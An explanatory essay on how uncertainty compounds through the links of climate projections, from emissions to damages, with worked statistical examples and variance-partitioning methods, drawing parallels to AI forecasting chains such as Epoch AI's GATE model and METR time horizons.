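# The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections and what it offers AI forecasting

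## The two forecasting chains

A climate projection is an estimate of how the Earth's climate would change if greenhouse gas emissions followed a stated path. Scientists estimate emissions from assumptions about population and the economy, then the concentration of gases in the air, then the warming, and finally the damage, sometimes in dollars. Each step from one quantity to the next is a link, and each link adds its own uncertainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, has assessed the research behind this chain in reports since 1990.

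People who forecast AI progress have recently built a similar chain. It runs from money to computer chips and algorithms, then to what AI systems can do, and finally to the share of human work they take over and the effect on the economy.

### The climate chain

The climate chain starts with how many people there are, how much they earn, and which technologies they use to produce energy and food. Climate researchers describe these in socio-economic scenarios. The best known are the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, each of which combines a narrative with figures for population and economic growth. Integrated assessment models, which typically combine the energy system, land use and the wider economy in one calculation, use these pathways to project emissions. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* on the IPCC's 2021 report explains that the models' output covers energy use, air pollution control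 and land use as well as greenhouse gases.

Emissions are measured in billions of tonnes, or gigatonnes, a year. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) estimates 38.0 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide for 2026, within about 0.1% of the year before. To include methane and the other gases, researchers convert each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect on a chosen measure of climate change over a chosen period. *Annex I*, the glossary to the IPCC's latest synthesis report, notes that equal amounts on this scale need not have equal effects on other measures.

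The next link converts emissions, a flow, into concentration, a stock measured in parts per million (ppm) of air. Before industrialization, the air held about 280 ppm of carbon dioxide. The gas leaves the air slowly and at uneven rates. According to the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, a glossary from 2021, 15 to 40% of any pulse stays in the air for more than 1,000 years, so even steady emissions at today's level keep raising the concentration. Earth system models, the most complex in the field, can calculate concentration from emissions. They solve the equations of physics for the atmosphere and ocean on a three-dimensional grid, and many add plants, soils and the carbon cycle.

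Modellers have often skipped the step from emissions to concentrations. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), the world's climate centres run the same experiments, and through the sixth round they fed ready-made concentrations into their scenario runs. For the seventh round, now beginning, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, ask them to start most runs from emissions instead, so that the results reflect uncertainty about the carbon cycle.

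Extra carbon dioxide traps heat. Scientists express the effect as radiative forcing, the change that some outside cause makes to the balance of energy entering and leaving the Earth, in watts per square metre. For carbon dioxide the relation is logarithmic. *Estimating Earth's Temperature Response with Transformed and Augmented OLS* (2026) relies on it, and in outline it is

F = a × ln(C / C₀)

where C is the concentration, C₀ is the pre-industrial 280 ppm and a is a constant. Each doubling therefore adds the same forcing: going from 280 to 560 ppm counts for as much as going from 560 to 1,120.

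The next link is global temperature, measured in degrees Celsius above the 1850–1900 average. The most important number here is climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide causes once the climate has settled. *Framing, Context and Methods* (Chen, Rojas and colleagues, 2021), the opening chapter of the IPCC's science report, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0 °C and a very likely range of 2.0 to 5.0 °C. Settling is slow because the oceans respond over decades to centuries.

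An Earth system model needs so much computing time that each centre can run only a few scenarios. For the rest, researchers use emulators, which are simple, fast models tuned to reproduce the global temperatures of the larger ones. The IPCC used emulators to sort a large set of emissions paths that no Earth system model had run. Emulators give little detail about particular places, however, and their results are doubtful outside the range of the runs used to tune them.

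A city engineer needs local figures, in degrees or millimetres of rain. Regional climate models supply them by simulating a limited area in finer detail, with a global run providing the conditions at its edges. Impact models then combine the local climate with population and income to estimate effects such as lost harvests or deaths from heat. Population thus enters the chain twice, first as a source of emissions and later as the number of people exposed to the impacts. Finally, economists estimate the impacts in money using a second class of integrated assessment model, which has a less detailed economy than the first class but includes the costs of climate change. They have used it to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm in dollars from one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

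Different teams run these models, and passing results from one team to the next is slow. In the sixth round of CMIP, the work from the first integrated assessment runs to the last climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, so the first years of the simulated future had already passed by the time it finished. Van Vuuren and colleagues assume in all their emissions scenarios that climate change has no impacts, so the scenarios leave out how floods and failed harvests could slow the economy that produces the emissions. They acknowledge that this omission matters most in the scenarios with the most warming.

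### The AI chain

*GATE* (2025), built by the research group Epoch AI, models the second chain. Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model too. Its three modules turn investment into computing power, computing power into the share of work that AI can do, and that share into economic output. Like the climate chain, it has economics at both ends and a physical quantity in the middle.

Investment, in dollars, buys chips. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for training AI when the model came out, as its yardstick. The H100 cost about $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second, or roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. That is about 10¹⁸ FLOP a year for each dollar. This rate holds only for small orders. Large installations also need power, cooling and fast connections between chips, and the supply chain limits how quickly a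 rush of orders can be filled, since a new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to begin production. Wear and obsolescence reduce the stock of computing hardware by around 30% a year.

Research spending also improves algorithms. Studies cited by Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a neural network to a given score halves every 9 to 16 months. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is the computation used to train or run AI multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some starting date. If a company keeps the same chips and its algorithms become twice as efficient, its effective compute doubles. Unlike a better chip design, which helps only on new purchases, better algorithms help on every chip already installed.

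Effective compute is roughly the AI counterpart of carbon dioxide equivalent for greenhouse gases. Both measures put different things on one scale, and both lose detail by doing so. Epoch AI acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and leaves out the supply and quality of data.

Effective compute increases capability, which has no natural unit. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains the procedure. METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds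 the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In December 2025, METR measured the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR researcher who explained these figures in January 2026 had no idea whether the true value was closer to 3.5 hours or 6.5. The time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and the AI system usually finishes them several times faster.

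Since May 2026, METR has also marked any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. The cause was already visible in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which reported that the enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the newest models could not do. Time horizons vary by type of work, and the January article put them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software.

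GATE goes directly from effective compute to the share of all work tasks that AI can perform. Below one threshold the share stays at its starting value, above another it is 100%, and in between it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. For example, with invented numbers, if the share began to rise at 10³² effective FLOP and reached 100% at 10³⁶, then at 10³⁴ it would be halfway between its starting value and 100%. The time horizon is hard to fit into this link. The METR researcher warned that doubling it does not double the degree of automation, because a system that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will require more human labour.

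The last step in the AI chain is output, measured in dollars. GATE treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that still need people limit total output however cheap the others become. Part of the output is then reinvested in chips and research, so an error about automation leads to an error about investment. In this respect, the AI chain is harder to handle than the climate chain as ScenarioMIP runs it.

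### Projections, scenarios and kinds of doubt

A forecast states what will happen. A projection states what would happen if a stated scenario came about, and a scenario is a plausible, internally consistent account of a possible future, usually without a probability. Two people can accept the same projection and still disagree about whether its scenario will come true. (Climate scientists mostly keep the word "prediction" for estimates that also start from the observed state of the climate, as a weather forecast does.)

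This difference helps when checking old projections. Chen and colleagues judge that past projections of global temperature were broadly consistent with what followed, especially after allowing for differences between the scenarios' forcing and the actual forcing, though they rate the evidence as limited. A modeller who had issued only a single forecast could not make that allowance, and so could not tell whether an error came from the model or from the assumed emissions.

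A toy calculation illustrates the remaining terms. A modeller wants to estimate the eventual warming under a scenario that fixes the world's emissions. The model first calculates the eventual carbon dioxide concentration, then multiplies climate sensitivity by the number of doublings from 280 ppm. Suppose the concentration could be anywhere from 500 to 620 ppm, with every value equally likely. Suppose also that sensitivity follows a lognormal distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side, with a 5% chance of being below 2 °C and a 5% chance of being above 5 °C. This is parameter uncertainty, meaning doubt about the value of a number inside a model whose form the modeller takes as given.

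Monte Carlo simulation combines the uncertainty in concentration with the uncertainty in sensitivity. A computer draws one value of each at random and calculates the warming. For instance, a concentration of 545 ppm and a sensitivity of 2.7 °C give 2.6 °C of warming. The computer repeats this ten thousand times and sorts the results. 5% of the results are at or below the 5th percentile, and half are at or below the 50th, or median. In this example, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are about 1.9, 3.1 and 5.1 °C. If the concentration were known to be exactly 560 ppm, they would be 2.0, 3.2 and 5.0 °C, so nearly all of the spread comes from sensitivity.

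More draws cannot reveal a mistake in the equation. The toy model treats sensitivity as the same at every temperature. If warming itself made the climate more sensitive, the true range would be higher, and more draws would only estimate the wrong range more precisely. Uncertainty about whether a model has the right form is called structural uncertainty. Climate scientists study it by comparing models that different groups have built differently, because varying the numbers inside one model may well understate the uncertainty, as Chen and colleagues point out.

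Measurements of AI have the same problem. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how the choice of analysis matters more as hard tasks run out. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the error bars on Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered those of earlier models by less, so it changed the slope of the trend as well as its level, and forecasters extend that slope into the future.

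Climate modellers have worked on their chain since the 1980s, long enough to meet such problems and make mistakes that others can now study. The AI chain in its present form is only a few years old. What can its builders learn from the climate modellers' experience?

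## The cascade of uncertainty and its arithmetic

Uncertainty builds up from one step of a climate projection to the next. Climate researchers call this the cascade of uncertainty, and they were drawing diagrams of it before the IPCC existed. Smith, Wilby and colleagues (2018), in *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty*, credit the first diagram to the American climatologist Stephen Schneider, who drew an "uncertainty explosion" in 1983. According to the IPCC's *Aggregation and the Cascade of Uncertainty* (2001), Schneider used the word "cascade", and "explosion" came from Ann Henderson-Sellers, a climate scientist in Australia. But Henderson-Sellers, in *An Antipodean Climate of Uncertainty?* (1993), wrote that others were already claiming an explosion, and she offered "cascade" as a less emotive word.

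A chapter in the science volume of the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001) has a diagram of the cascade for people who build climate scenarios. The links run from unknown emissions through concentrations, forcing and the climate's response to regional detail, according to the chapter's *Executive Summary*. The volume on impacts multiplied the ranges from link to link until they also covered economic, social and political consequences. But the IPCC acknowledged there that nobody had joined the probability distributions for the entire chain, from emissions to the money value of the damage. New and Hulme (2000), in *Representing uncertainty in climate change scenarios*, had joined several links by Monte Carlo simulation, but the widening at the far end of the diagram was illustrative, not calculated.

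In 2010 Rob Wilby and Suraje Dessai, who study adaptation to climate change, redrew the cascade as a pyramid. Its rows, from top to bottom, are future society, emissions, global climate models, regional scenarios, impact models, local impacts and adaptation, and each row is wider than the one above. Wilby and Dessai used the picture to argue for starting from the local decision rather than from the top.

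### Why the range should grow

The argument behind these pictures starts from the fact that the evidence does not single out one emissions scenario, climate model or impact model. A thorough modeller therefore runs every defensible version of each link on every output of the link above. Four emissions scenarios, ten climate models and five impact models give 4 × 10 × 5 = 200 results. Because each version responds a little differently, the range from the lowest result to the highest can only grow with each link.

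This is partly right. If the modeller adds an eleventh climate model, all 200 earlier results stay in the set, so the range of final results cannot shrink. But the range need not widen between warming and damage. Warming is in degrees and damage in dollars, so a modeller can only compare their relative spreads, and the spread may be smaller for damage than for warming. If a town's sea wall stands two metres above high tide and estimates of sea-level rise run from 30 to 80 centimetres, the highest estimate is almost three times the lowest, yet the flood damage, leaving storms aside, is zero in every case. Smith and Stern (2011) make the general point that a large uncertainty in one link may prove critical or irrelevant to the consequences for people.

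Henderson-Sellers expected the overall range to grow as long as every stage was uncertain, but did not know by how much. Two reviewers of the article disagreed about whether impacts were more or less uncertain than the climate, and Henderson-Sellers ended up writing of an uncertainty "explosion, cascade or slump".

### What multiplication does to spread

Many links in the climate chain multiply. Warming, for instance, is roughly the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide times the number of tonnes. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and when independent quantities add up, so do their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). If a link turns X into Y = k × Xᵇ, and the coefficient k is uncertain too, then

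ln Y = ln k + b × ln X

s(Y)² = s(k)² + b² × s(X)²

where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The exponent b multiplies the spread that comes in from the link above, and the coefficient then adds a variance of its own.

An illustrative example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Let damages be proportional to the square of warming, so that

damages = coefficient × (warming per tonne × tonnes)²

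Suppose all the uncertain quantities follow lognormal distributions, so that their logarithms follow bell curves. Suppose also that their one-standard-deviation factors are 1.3 for the tonnes, 1.35 for warming per tonne and 1.8 for the damage coefficient. A factor of 1.35 means a 68% chance that the true value lies between the median divided by 1.35 and the median times 1.35.

| Quantity | Standard deviation of its logarithm | One-standard-deviation factor |
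|---|---|---|
| Warming per tonne | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| Tonnes | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Warming | 0.40 | 1.49 |
| Warming squared | 0.80 | 2.22 |
| Damage coefficient | 0.59 | 1.80 |
| Damages | 0.99 | 2.69 |

The final factor is about 2.7. Multiplying the individual factors together, with the ones for warming squared, would give 5.5. The result is much smaller because independent errors often partly cancel. For example, when warming per tonne is higher than expected, emissions may well be lower. Squaring the warming doubles the logarithm of its error without any such cancellation. This raises the factor from 1.49 to 2.22, a larger increase than the very uncertain damage coefficient adds afterwards.

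In the AI chain, a growth rate that runs for several years also acts like an exponent. Of the earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, the fastest (a halving every 9 months) gives 1.5 times as much progress after one year as the slowest (every 16 months). After five years it gives about 7.5 times as much, a roughly 100-fold gain in efficiency compared with 13-fold. The gap widens because the forecast covers more years, even though the evidence about the rate is the same.

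### The mean and the median

Suppose the median damages in the example are $1 trillion a year. The 5th percentile is then about $0.2 trillion and the 95th about $5.1 trillion. The few very costly outcomes at the high end pull the mean above the median. The mean of a lognormal quantity is the median times e to the power s²/2, which here gives $1.6 trillion. Almost 70% of the possible outcomes are below that mean.

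A modeller who runs the chain once, with every input at its median, gets $1 trillion and may call it the central estimate. Expected damages are more useful for weighing costs against benefits, and they are $1.6 trillion. Setting each input to its mean still gives too little, $1.4 trillion, because the average of a square is larger than the square of an average.

The mean also depends on how uncertain the links are. If economists raised the factor for the damage coefficient from 1.8 to 2.5 but kept the coefficient's median the same, median damages would stay at $1 trillion and the mean would rise to $2.1 trillion. Learning that a link is less certain than people thought can therefore raise expected damages even if the best guesses stay the same.

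### Stacked extremes

In the example, a cautious modeller who estimates the 95th percentile of damages by setting every input at its own 95th percentile gets about 17 times the median, when the true figure is about 5 times. The chance of damages reaching 17 times the median is roughly 1 in 450, so this estimate is at about the 99.8th percentile. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows that the size of the overestimate depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. If the inputs are independent, equally uncertain and simply multiplied, multiplying two 95th percentiles gives the 99th percentile of the result, and multiplying five gives the 99.99th.

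Impact researchers have made a related mistake with ranges. According to the IPCC's *Risk assessment approaches* (2001), several studies of Australian water resources treated the extremes of projected regional change as just as likely as the middle. Those projections multiplied a range for global warming by a range for local change per degree. If values are drawn at random from both ranges, few of the products are extreme, because an extreme product needs an extreme draw from both. The IPCC also warned that feeding the upper and lower limits of the ranges into impact models commonly produces a range of results too wide to help anyone choose how to adapt.

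The IPCC's 2001 report gives a sense of the size of the error. It projected a warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100 if governments adopted no climate policies, but gave no probabilities for any part of the range. The ends of the range came from the most extreme combinations of emissions scenario and climate model. Wigley and Raper estimated the probabilities in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001). They ran the simple climate model behind the IPCC's range for every combination of 35 emissions scenarios, 25 values of climate sensitivity, and five values each for the carbon cycle, the effect of aerosols (fine particles in the air, which mostly cool the climate) and the mixing of heat into the deep ocean. Across these 109,375 runs, 90% of the distribution lay between 1.7 and 4.9 °C, with only 0.6% above 5.8 °C and 1.7% below 1.4 °C.

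Stacking explains only part of the gap at the top. Wigley and Raper also corrected an error in a formula for ozone, and the correction lowered the IPCC's highest figures by up to 0.2 °C. Their odds also depend on treating all 35 scenarios as equally likely, although the scenarios' creators had refused to name a most likely one. Wigley and Raper varied the parameters of a single model, and they acknowledged that structural uncertainty could make the true range wider.

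Modellers can also understate the range of possible outcomes. The IPCC's *Approaches for Representing Uncertainties* (2001) calls it a severe limitation that researchers had modelled only a few of the possible outcomes at each stage. Most climate simulations used in impact studies at the time assumed the same 1% annual growth in greenhouse gas concentration. So a study can exaggerate the likelihood of its extremes and still leave out much of what could happen.

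### Unequal layers

In 2014, in Climate Lab Book's *The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections*, the climate scientist Ed Hawkins objected that the pyramid might suggest that all its layers matter equally. Hawkins knew of nobody who had drawn the cascade from data, and drew one using global temperatures from the fifth round of CMIP. Its top layer shows the emissions pathways, the middle layer the climate models, and the bottom layer internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate produces by itself. The layers' order of importance changed with the date of the projection. The bottom layer was incomplete, because many centres had run their model only once for each pathway.

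Because spreads are squared before they are added, a layer with a small spread adds little to the total. Adding a fourth link with a factor of 1.1 to the illustrative chain would raise the factor for damages only from 2.69 to 2.70. Wigley and Raper found the same pattern in their climate runs. With only emissions and climate sensitivity uncertain, the 90% range was 1.71 to 4.71 °C. Adding uncertainty in the carbon cycle raised the top to 4.84 °C, and adding aerosols and ocean mixing as well gave 1.68 to 4.87 °C. The first two sources produce nearly all of the spread, so a diagram that gave all five equal standing would misrepresent the chain.

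### Errors that reinforce or offset each other

Everything so far has assumed independent errors. When two multiplied quantities have a correlation r between their logarithms, the variance of the product gains an extra term:

s² = s₁² + s₂² + 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

In the example, a correlation of +0.5 between warming per tonne and the number of tonnes would raise the factor for damages from 2.7 to 3.1, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 2.3. If all three inputs were perfectly correlated, the factor would be 5.5, and stacking the 95th percentiles would give the right answer.

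There are reasons to expect correlations in both chains. Wigley and Raper thought that rapid, visibly harmful warming would probably prompt governments to cut emissions, so emissions would tend to be lower if each tonne caused more warming. In the AI chain, the obvious correlation is positive, because investment pays for both chips and research on algorithms. A forecaster who underestimates investment will probably underestimate both, and one who treats them as independent will report too narrow a range of effective compute.

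A strong enough negative correlation can narrow the range, contrary to the claim that it can only grow. In the example, if the damage coefficient's correlation with warming were below about −0.37, damages would have less relative uncertainty than the square of warming used to calculate them, even though the coefficient is itself uncertain.

Hawkins suggested that heat stress might be a real case of this, and there was already evidence for it. People cool themselves by sweating, which works badly in humid air, so the danger of a hot day depends on both temperature and humidity. *Robust projections of combined humidity and temperature extremes* (Fischer and Knutti, 2013) compared climate models and found that those with more warming also had a larger fall in relative humidity. A model that is too hot is then also too dry, and the two errors partly cancel in a measure of heat stress. The uncertainty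 in such measures was therefore much smaller than it would be if the errors in temperature and humidity were independent. The relationship was especially strong in the interiors of continents in the subtropics and middle latitudes, where the models have the largest changes in hot extremes, and the paper found it consistent with basic thermodynamics. The models' errors about today's climate also largely cancelled.

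This is good evidence against adding up errors as if they were independent. It is weaker evidence that the combination is more certain than temperature alone, because that would require a stronger negative correlation. If temperature and humidity contributed equal spreads to an index, independent errors would give the index 1.41 times the spread of either one. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce that factor to 1, and −0.8 would reduce it to 0.63.

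### Links that squeeze

The shape of a link can narrow the spread even when all errors are independent. The link from concentration to forcing is logarithmic, so each extra part per million adds less forcing than the one before. The earlier toy range of 500 to 620 ppm is 220 to 340 ppm above the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm. The high end of that increase is 1.55 times the low end, but the corresponding forcings differ by a factor of only 1.37. Near a doubling of carbon dioxide, forcing grows roughly as the increase in concentration raised to the power 0.72, and near a tripling the exponent is about 0.61.

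The result depends on what the modeller compares. The total concentrations, 500 and 620 ppm, differ by a factor of only 1.24, so the forcing looks more uncertain than they do. The added gas is the better comparison for a chain that starts from emissions, because emissions determine only what is added to the original 280 ppm. The step from concentrations to forcing also adds uncertainty of its own. Even for a given path of concentrations, the IPCC's *Uncertainties in converting emissions to concentrations* (2001) describes considerable uncertainty about the forcing, above all from aerosols.

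In Epoch AI's GATE model, the link from effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can perform is also logarithmic. With the invented thresholds used earlier, 10³² and 10³⁶ effective FLOP, a threefold error in compute moves that share by 12% of the distance between its starting value and full automation. A tenfold error in the same direction in both thresholds moves it by 25% of that distance. A forecaster who uses such a model and knows spending and chip prices to within a factor of three would gain more from better evidence about the thresholds than about spending or prices.

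### Analyse, bound or crystallise

Few teams have the resources to run every version of every link. Smith and colleagues sort the alternatives into three strategies. Their paper is conceptual and draws on examples from climate and weather research, without an experiment comparing the strategies.

Analysing the uncertainty means running as much of the cascade as possible. CMIP does this for climate models, and a sister project does it for models of impacts. Smith and colleagues think complete coverage is unattainable even for these projects, and they worry that decision-makers, overwhelmed by the information, may fall back on the average of all the runs. The average hides the extremes, which are often what decision-makers most need to know about, and it can fall between two clusters of results, where there are hardly any runs.

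Bounding the uncertainty means passing only the most extreme cases from each link to the next. This suits a builder who must know how bad things could get during the life of a structure. British regulators ask the developers of new nuclear power stations to consider a credible maximum scenario, and point them to a set of climate scenarios more extreme than the usual national projections. In Québec, dams must withstand either a flood expected once in 10,000 years or the largest flood considered possible, depending on their category, though the rules make no explicit allowance for climate change. Smith and colleagues note that experts may disagree about which extreme is still plausible. Passing on the extremes at every link is also the same stacking that turned 5 times the median into 17 times. That may be acceptable for a dam, where failure could do enormous damage, but it would mislead someone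 who took the result for a 1-in-20 case.

Crystallising the uncertainty means taking a representative sample at each link and running only that. Weather forecasters have to work this way because a forecast that takes too long is useless. Smith and colleagues give the UK Met Office's 42-run ensemble as an example. A well-chosen sample keeps most of the information with far fewer runs. They find, however, that researchers often choose the number of runs and which ones to include without a scientific reason or a particular decision in mind. They want the people who will use the results to help choose the sampling strategy from the start, based on the question, the risks and the budget. That choice also requires knowing how much of the spread each link contributes, or the sample may include too few runs at the links that matter most.

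## Splitting the spread among scenarios, models and natural variability

Climate scientists can measure how much each source adds to the spread of projections by running several models under several emissions scenarios and splitting up the variance of the results. Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton did this for temperature in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009), before Hawkins drew the cascade from data. They used 15 global models from the third round of CMIP, each run once under a high, a medium and a low emissions scenario, for a total of 45 runs.

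Their three sources match the layers of Hawkins's later diagram: scenario uncertainty, model uncertainty (the difference between models that receive the same forcing) and internal variability. Model uncertainty combines parameter and structural uncertainty, because climate models differ in both their parameter values and their structure.

### Three variances from 45 runs

A single run combines the climate's response to greenhouse gases with random fluctuations. Hawkins and Sutton separated the two by fitting a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial, to each run from 1950 to 2099. They took the curve as the response and the residuals, the departures from the curve, as internal variability. Then they calculated three variances:

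V = the variance of the residuals in each run, averaged over the models

M(t) = the variance across the models' curves in year t under one scenario, averaged over the three scenarios

S(t) = the variance in year t across the three scenarios' average curves

and added them up:

T(t) = V + M(t) + S(t)

The three variances add up to the total variance only if the sources are independent. The method also assumes that internal variability stays the same size throughout the century and that a smooth curve closely follows the true response. The estimated standard deviation of internal variability was about 0.12 °C for global temperature in a single year and about 0.05 °C for a ten-year average. Hawkins and Sutton gave more weight to models that had warmed by about the observed amount up to 2000, but this made little difference.

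### Chance first, scenarios last

The three scenarios gave nearly identical global temperatures until about 2025, and scenario uncertainty stayed very small for roughly the first 30 years. Almost all of the early spread came from differences between models and from internal variability. Internal variability stays the same size in degrees while the warming grows, so it soon matters less, and 40 years ahead it was only about ±10% of the expected warming. Total uncertainty as a fraction of the expected warming was lowest at around 40 years, because before then the warming is still small compared with the fluctuations and the disagreement between models, and afterwards the scenarios diverge.

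Lehner, Deser and colleagues, including Hawkins, repeated the split for the next two rounds of CMIP in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020). They calculated each source's share of the variance at each point on the map, using ten-year average temperatures relative to 1995–2014, then averaged the shares over the globe. Internal variability accounts for the variance that scenarios and models do not.

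| Decade | CMIP round | Scenarios | Models | Internal variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | Fifth | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| 2015–2024 | Sixth | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| 2045–2054 | Fifth | 65% | 26% | 9% |
| 2045–2054 | Sixth | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| 2085–2094 | Fifth | 74% | 24% | 2% |
| 2085–2094 | Sixth | 54% | 45% | 1% |

In both rounds, internal variability's share of the spread shrinks over time and the scenarios' share grows. At mid-century, though, scenarios contribute most in the fifth round and models contribute most in the sixth. One reason is that the sixth-round models differed more in how much warming they projected. Another is that the fifth-round scenarios started after 2005 and the sixth-round ones after 2014, so the older scenarios had nine more years to diverge. Whether emissions or models matter more for the 2040s therefore depends partly on the year in which the modellers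 stopped using historical data.

The split also varies greatly by region. Hawkins and Sutton found that models accounted for more than 70% of the variance at high latitudes in the fourth decade, probably because they represent the feedbacks that amplify polar warming differently. At the end of the century, models still mattered more than scenarios at high latitudes, while scenarios dominated in the tropics. Natural variability can also remain large in one region long after it has become negligible for the globe. *Chapter 7* of a guide by the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) gives a regional example in which two runs of the same model under the same scenario differ by 1 °C in their averages for 2081–2100.

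The Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards show a similar delay before scenarios matter. *Past, present, and future variability of Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Coquereau, Sévellec and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of these currents using ten sixth-round models with several runs each. The scenarios begin in 2015, but the differences between them stay small until about 2050 and then grow quickly. Differences between models are the largest source of uncertainty throughout.

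### Rain

In a poster on the method, Hawkins and Sutton reported that internal variability accounted for about half of the uncertainty in the next decade's temperature in most regions, but 60–85% for June-to-August rainfall. Scenarios usually contributed little to the uncertainty in rainfall, even late in the century. For winter rain and snow near Seattle, Lehner and colleagues found that internal variability still accounted for over 70% of the uncertainty at the end of the century.

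A scenario with less global warming can have a larger regional change. In NCAR's example of summer rainfall in East Asia, the scenario with the least global warming has the largest near-term change, because regional aerosol emissions differ between scenarios.

A water engineer therefore learns little from comparing one high-emissions run with one low-emissions run, because much of the difference may be due to chance.

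### When chance looks like disagreement

The main weakness of the 2009 method is its smooth curve. Some natural fluctuations last for decades, and a flexible curve follows them. The method then attributes part of the internal variability to the model's response to greenhouse gases, and so counts it as disagreement between models.

Lehner and colleagues measured this error with seven large ensembles, each made by running a single model 16 to 100 times with slightly different starting conditions. An ensemble's average is a good estimate of the response, and the spread around it is internal variability, so no curve is needed. To test the old method, they treated the runs of one ensemble as if each came from a different model and fitted the polynomials. True model uncertainty was zero, so any that appeared was an error of the method.

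For global temperature, the error peaked at about 10% of the total variance around 2020 and fell below 5% by 2040. For global rainfall, it reached about 25% in the 2020s. For temperature in the British Isles, it peaked at 10% to 50%, depending on the ensemble, and for monsoon rainfall in the Sahel it persisted all century. The 2009 results for global temperature therefore hold up well, partly because errors in individual fits tend to average out over many models. The regional results, which matter most to planners, are less reliable. On maps of rainfall for the fourth decade, the old method attributed 59% of the variance to models, compared with 34% using the large ensembles.

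The large ensembles also gave different estimates of internal variability. It accounted for about 40% or about 80% of the uncertainty in Sahel rainfall in the first half of the century, depending on the model. Internal variability can also change over time. It increases with warming for summer temperature in parts of Europe and decreases over the Southern Ocean, and Coquereau and colleagues found that it falls as the Atlantic circulation weakens.

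Averaging several runs of each model reduces the contamination but does not remove it. If the internal variance is V and each model has n runs, the variance across the models' averages is roughly

M + V / n

With one run per model, all of V remains. *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections* (2026), for example, divides the spread into shares from global and regional climate models using one run of each of 31 model combinations, and acknowledges that both shares still include internal variability.

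The remainder can be large even with five runs. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, compared five AI models of the atmosphere with five physics-based ones. For monthly temperatures over land, the AI models had an internal variance of 2.37 °C² and a variance between their averages of 0.73 °C². A fifth of 2.37 is 0.47, so by this rough formula well over half of the apparent disagreement between the AI models is chance variation that averaging did not remove. Landsberg and colleagues warn about this bias, and found that correcting for it did not change the comparison between the two groups.

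### The interaction between model and scenario

The 2009 sum also omits the variance that arises when models respond differently to the same change of scenario. Suppose model A warms by 1 °C under low emissions and 3 °C under high emissions, while model B is twice as sensitive and warms by 2 °C and 6 °C. The average of all four results is 3 °C. The models' averages are 2 and 4 °C, with a variance of 1, and the scenarios' averages are 1.5 and 4.5 °C, with a variance of 2.25. These two variances add up to 3.25, which is 0.25 less than the total variance of the four results.

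The missing part is the interaction between model and scenario. If their effects added, model A's warming under low emissions would be the overall mean minus 1 °C for being the cooler model and minus 1.5 °C for low emissions, or 0.5 °C. It actually warms by 1 °C. All four results differ from their additive values by 0.5 °C, so the interaction contributes 0.5², or 0.25, to the variance.

Yip, Ferro and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty in Climate Predictions*, included the interaction by using analysis of variance, a standard statistical method for dividing variation among several factors. They wrote each result as

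x = μ + α(model) + β(scenario) + γ(model, scenario) + ε

where μ is the overall average, α and β are the separate effects of model and scenario, γ is the interaction and ε is the departure of a single run from the average for its model and scenario. The variances then add up exactly:

T = V + M + S + I

The method needs no smooth curve, because repeated runs show the internal variability directly. But the sample is smaller, since only seven third-round models had at least two runs under each of the three scenarios, which gave 42 runs. With only two runs per model and scenario, the estimate of V is also half of what it should be if the runs are treated as a sample from an unlimited number of possible runs.

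The interaction grew to about 5% of the variance within two decades and stayed there. By the end of the century it was larger than internal variability. Otherwise the results largely agreed with those of 2009, because Hawkins and Sutton had counted the interaction as part of the disagreement between models, so their model uncertainty equals M + I. In the example, the variance between the two models is 0.25 under low emissions and 2.25 under high emissions, and the average, 1.25, is this sum.

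Much of the interaction comes from multiplication. The example has none on a logarithmic scale, because model B warms twice as much as model A under both scenarios. For a chain of multiplied links, modellers can avoid some of the interaction by splitting the variance of the product's logarithm.

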